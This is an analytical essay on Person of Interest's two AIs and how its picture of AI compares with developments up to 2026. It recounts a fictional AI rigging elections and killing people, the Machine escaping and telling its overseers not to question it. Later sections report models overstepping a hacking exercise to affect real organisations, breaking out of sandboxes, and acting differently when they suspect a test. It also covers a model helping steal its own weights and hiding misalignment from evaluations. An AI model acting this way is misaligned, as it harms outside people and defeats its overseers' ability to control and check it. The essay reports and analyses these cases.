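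In "Panopticon", the first episode of season four, Samaritan has standing mandates to eliminate threats to national security and threats to its own survival. It interprets both freely. In "Prophets", it is rigging elections, 58 of them according to The A.V. Club. A pollster notices that one result makes no sense, so Samaritan has an unstable man fired and expects the pollster to die in the shooting that follows.

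The season ends with the "correction", in which Samaritan has people it considers disloyal or disruptive killed or taken away. Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, called it a "reshuffling of the deck" in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015). Samaritan's agents seize Control during the correction, which makes the Machine's promise to save her look less sinister.

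According to Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan aims to arrange the world so that humanity works as efficiently as possible, and it eliminates anyone who gets in the way. It doesn't hate people, but *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest': S04E10* argues that it lacks the capacity to consider the harm this order does, while the Machine's moral code lets it consider how its actions harm people. Samaritan can surely count the dead, but it doesn't seem to treat their deaths as a reason to stop.

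### The cost of Finch's limits

Finch's team may have had a chance to prevent all this. In "Death Benefit", the Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who speaks publicly against government surveillance. He is secretly helping Decima push through the law it needs, in return for stock tips. The gunmen following him are bodyguards, and Reese realises that they are protecting McCourt from Reese's own team. He concludes that the Machine wants McCourt dead.

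Finch tries to persuade McCourt and then to bribe him, but fails. Reese is prepared to shoot him. Shaw has come to like saving lives, but thinks they should trust the Machine. Finch answers that their purpose has always been to save lives. If the Machine now wants murder, he says, "That's a place I can't go." They leave McCourt alive, and he sees the legislation through.

Root blames this decision, saying in "Deus Ex Machina" that any chance of stopping Samaritan ended "when we didn't kill the congressman". Doux Reviews counts dozens of innocent deaths as a result but leaves open whether the team should have committed murder to prevent them.

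Finch's refusal was reasonable given what he knew. He had a number and knew the politician was corrupt, but he could only guess what the number meant. Greer already had a senator on his side and might well have found another congressman. The Machine didn't send Root, who would have obeyed, and TV Tropes interprets this as the Machine leaving the choice to Finch.

But the sealed design made the choice much harder. A Machine that could explain itself might have told Finch what it foresaw, how sure it was and whether anything short of killing would work. Finch's rule against conversation, which is separate from his rule against murder, deserves much of the blame for that difficulty.

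Later events give Root's view more support. In "Asylum", the Machine reveals its location in exchange for her life and Finch's, and Samaritan nearly destroys the Machine. In "ShotSeeker", small copies of the two systems fight more than ten billion simulated battles, and the Machine's copy loses every one. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Root implies that Samaritan is stronger because Finch bound the Machine to preserve human life.

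Finch partly accepts a more open design when he rebuilds the Machine in season five, letting it keep its memories and answer questions directly. In "SNAFU", the rebuilt Machine at first can't tell the past from the present, treats his old attempts to shut it down as current threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by showing it the people they have saved together. He later closes the system again.

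Root secretly adds code that would let the Machine defend itself, but only with Finch's permission, and she leaves its morals unchanged. Finch gives permission after her death, and a copy of the Machine defeats Samaritan in the final episode, "return 0". Root's code may well have made that victory possible, although the Machine suggests that it lost to Samaritan in simulations because it knew it had other options.

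### Who made Samaritan dangerous?

In ".exe", the episode before the finale, Finch is at NSA headquarters with a computer virus that needs only a spoken password to destroy both AIs. According to TVmaze's *.exe Recap*, Greer captures Finch and shows him the good that Samaritan has done. A colleague adds that it has killed only a small minority of people. Greer says that a catastrophe is coming, that Samaritan is building an ark, and that it wants the Machine as a companion.

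Finch accuses Greer of corrupting Claypool's work, and Greer denies it. Finch then says they will never know whether Samaritan has any concern for human life, so he will never give up control to the two AIs.

Greer smiles. He reasons that if Finch won't cede control, Finch can't have trusted the Machine with the password, so killing him will stop the virus. The door seals and Samaritan begins to suffocate them both. Greer dies willingly. The Machine gets Finch out by flashing the door code on his phone, and he discovers that it has known the password all along. It could have set off the virus itself, but it left the decision to him.

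Greer's reasoning was sensible, but his conclusion was false because Finch had no idea how much the Machine knew. Finch's limits on its knowledge had failed again, but the Machine was still willing to let him choose whether to destroy it.

The accusation of corruption has some merit. TV Tropes holds Decima responsible for Samaritan's "further development and unshackling". Greer had Samaritan hunt Finch before it was fully operational, and handed it command when it asked him for orders. He also had a motive to deny any corruption, because he wanted to believe he was serving pure logic.

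Finch's defence of Claypool assumes that a good man's AI would have been good if nobody had interfered, but Finch's own experience is strong evidence against this. He was a good man too, and 42 of his 43 versions of the Machine turned on him or on each other, or tried to escape, without Greer's involvement. Claypool never had the chance to find out whether Samaritan would do the same, and Greer had no wish to correct it.

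In the episode ".exe", the Machine shows Finch a simulated world in which he never built it and Samaritan comes to power unopposed. Greer is in that world too, so the simulation can't show what Samaritan would have become without him.

Finch eventually accepts some of the blame for Samaritan's existence. "I helped bring you into this world," he tells it, in a line quoted at the top of the Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan*. He had refused to kill McCourt, and he had given the government an AI it couldn't direct or question, which is why its officials were so ready to buy one from Greer.

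## How was the episode received, and how does its picture of AI hold up in 2026?

About 12.10 million Americans watched "Aletheia" the night it aired, according to the ratings company Nielsen. "Lethe" had drawn 12.40 million three weeks earlier, so the series lost few viewers over the Christmas break. Another 4.5 million people watched a recording within a week, for a total of 16.62 million. The episode won its time slot, and the only CBS programmes with bigger audiences that night were *NCIS* and *Intelligence*, a new drama about an agent with a computer chip in his brain.

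Matt Fowler of IGN scored the episode 8.8 out of 10, and Phil Dyess-Nugent of The A.V. Club gave it an A−. Both praised Saul Rubinek as Claypool. Dyess-Nugent thought the episode was at its best in Claypool's quiet scenes with Finch, and wrote that Rubinek's performance "grows more weirdly beautiful with every line". He also admired Amy Acker's eyes, which go dead when Root is beaten and light up when she talks about the Machine. Fowler singled out the scene in which Root speaks for the Machine, which he described as more or less the Machine's first words.

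The Machine made some viewers think of religion. PopOptiq compared it to a benevolent god whose plans people can see only in pieces. A reader commenting at Doux Reviews compared Root to Moses, who was allowed a glimpse of God's back. Another was bothered that the other characters, especially Finch, weren't more frightened of something "one launch code away from being Skynet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. That concern was reasonable, given what the Machine had just said to Control.

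The main complaint was about Reese. Dyess-Nugent called his crisis "pouting", and Fowler called him a "depressed drag" but was glad the writers hadn't cured him quickly. Doux Reviews objected most strongly, because Reese took his grief out on Fusco, who had lost Carter too. One of its readers defended Reese as a man who had now lost two women he cared about, the second partly because of him.

The same reader found Root hard to believe. A bullet grazes her shoulder and she lies helpless on the floor, yet later she overcomes the guards around her cage with only a knife. The Machine's coded message partly explains this, but after Control's interrogation she is in no condition to fight. The episode avoids the problem by not showing the fight.

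### What the makers intended

Nolan told Gizmodo in the week of the broadcast that he took the idea of a second Machine partly from the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In the film, an American computer in charge of nuclear weapons discovers that the Soviet Union has built one like it, and the two join forces to rule humanity. He also had the Manhattan Project in mind, because the United States built the first atomic bomb but other countries soon had their own. The comparison is loose, since Samaritan comes from the US government's own cancelled contracts, not from a foreign power.

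Plageman described Decima as a composite of data-gathering companies, including Google, Palantir and the traffic app Waze, and said that Greer considers the nation state out of date. Nolan thought it bizarre that people trusted Google more than the NSA even though nobody believed Google knew less. This part of the story has aged well, because private companies now build the most capable AI systems and governments come to them as customers, much as Senator Garrison comes to Greer.

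The show was originally about surveillance. Nolan told Smithsonian Magazine that much of the Machine's mechanism came from Total Information Awareness, a cancelled Pentagon programme. Robohub's *‘Person of Interest’ Season 4 will tackle big questions about AI* (2014) reports that by September 2014 Plageman felt Snowden's leaks had shown that such surveillance was real. The fourth season turned to AI.

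In Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, an interview from just after the third season, Nolan rejected the idea of a good AI and an evil one. He also wondered what ideas Greer had altered Samaritan with "beyond its original coding". That supports Finch in his later argument with Greer, who denies having corrupted Samaritan, but not conclusively, because the argument aired two years after the interview and the writers may have changed their minds.

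Plageman said in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet* that nobody knows whether an AI would have a sense of morality, so the writers created one that does and one that may not. As an experiment, this is badly controlled, because Samaritan differs from the Machine in its creator, upbringing and master, and viewers can't tell from the series which of these made it dangerous.

In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses Reflect on the Drama’s Journey*, Nolan recalled that CBS could accept one invisible, all-knowing character but was uneasy about a second, Samaritan. Plageman added that Samaritan stayed a season longer than CBS would have liked. Nolan argued that you can't introduce an enemy that sees everything and then throw it away.

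In the 2014 interview, Nolan also predicted "some form of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of mental work) within five to ten years, possibly before the series ended. He meant roughly human-like intelligence. The series ended in 2016 without it, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well within his ten years, though whether it was roughly human-like is debatable. He also expected several AIs to emerge and compete, as different forms of life did. Several companies now sell rival models, though so far the competition is mostly between the companies for customers.

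### The fifteenth anniversary

The series turned fifteen on September 22, 2026. In *15 Years Ago Today*, an article for SlashFilm, Motamayor (2026) described a crime show that grew into a cold war between two AIs, and called its ideas about AI "prescient". Two weeks later, Wicho (2026) argued in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, that the series is much more relevant now than when it began. Wicho, who had watched all five seasons that summer, mentions the question of whether an AI's aims match its users' needs, and the current use of AI to choose targets in war. The post also mistakenly places the premiere almost fifteen years before ChatGPT, instead of eleven.

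*When AI represents humanity's hope*, a 2026 column in Le Regard Libre, recommended the series for another reason. The previous column had treated AI as a danger to cinema, whereas in this story AI "plays the right role, for once". That description fits the Machine, at least most of the time.

These writers are judging the whole series, and mainly the questions it raises. The technology in "Aletheia" has held up less evenly.

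### Stealing a finished AI

Someone could steal a modern AI model by copying one very large file. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Developers spend enormous sums on training to produce these numbers, but anyone who copies the file gets them for almost nothing. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online.

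Even the two tapes are plausible. A standard LTO-3 backup cartridge, the newest of its type in 2005, held 400 gigabytes. Two could store 400 billion weights at two bytes each, about as many as in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Greer's next problem is also realistic, because a stolen model still needs a lot of hardware to run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of dangers from the company's own models, covers the security of model weights in its part on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report lists weight security among several measures for blocking harmful actions, along with sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. The concern is presumably that a model might help get its own weights out of the company. That would be more like the Machine's own escape in the series than Decima's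 theft at the bank.

Decima's false bank manager stole the only copy of Samaritan, so Claypool and Finch could have ended the danger by destroying it first. A company today keeps its model's weights on many machines, so destroying one copy would not be enough. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the originals in place, and the owner may not notice. Nor could a lone inventor hide such a model from an employer, since training one takes large teams and whole data centres. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them.

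Samaritan also stays valuable for an unrealistically long time. Claypool finished it in 2005, and nine years later it is still one of the two most powerful AIs in the world. In 2026, a language model from 2017 would be of only historical interest. A thief would want the latest weights, and would probably need to steal newer ones when the next model came out.

Real AI models can be copied more reliably than the Machine can in the series. In season five, Finch's team has to rebuild the Machine from a compressed version in a briefcase. Nolan told TVLine that this was like growing it from a strand of DNA, and that it might not come back as the same Machine. An exact copy of a real model's weights, run with the same software, is the same model, with the same flaws.

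### Giving an AI values

Finch protected people from the Machine by restricting what its users could get from it and by teaching it to care about human life. Developers now do both. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

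The Machine also gives Finch and Root different access, but it makes that decision itself. Anthropic decides what access people have to Claude, and can change it without asking the model.

The teaching has a counterpart in the documents companies now write about how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it hopes the model will have and explains why. It also asks Claude, for now, to put support for human oversight above its other ethical judgements where they conflict, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. The Machine breaks this rule in "Aletheia" when it orders Control not to question its judgement. Viewers naturally take the Machine's side because Control is a torturer, but a badly trained AI could be just as sure of itself.

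Models today acquire their values very differently from any AI in the series. Developers begin with gradient descent, in which the model predicts the next word of a text and they calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on examples and scores for good behaviour. Claypool's evolutionary method had no such calculation to guide its changes. Finch's lessons for the Machine are a little like the later stage of modern training, except that developers can adjust the weights directly and don't have to rely on the system to take in a lesson.

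Checking the result is still hard, and the series is most accurate on this point. Anthropic argues in its risk report that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers, which include Mythos 5. It offers four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its direct tests. Each alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the four are fairly independent. But a model good at appearing well-meaning could make more than one of them misleading at once, and Finch faced the same difficulty in choosing a version of the Machine.

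### Keeping an AI inside its limits

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that automated tests had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, but this did not rule out serious misbehaviour in another test. That summer the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations.

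In a smaller incident, an outside tester saw the next version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

By November the test results were much better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Nobody in the series has a measurement like this for either AI. Finch knows that the Machine has escaped, but he can't estimate how likely it is to overstep again.

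The percentages apply to Anthropic's scenarios, though, and may not carry over to ordinary use. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the drop came in controlled tests. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. A model might behave well partly because it thinks it is being watched, and Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5.2's suspicion makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

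The motives also seem different from the Machine's. The Machine escaped to protect itself. In monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. This resembles Samaritan's loose reading of its orders in season four more than an escape, though the harm Samaritan does is far greater.

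A developer can run a model through the same scenario hundreds of times, each time with no memory of the last. Finch's nightly deletion of the Machine's memories should have let him do something similar, but the Machine had found a way around the deletion and would have remembered the test.
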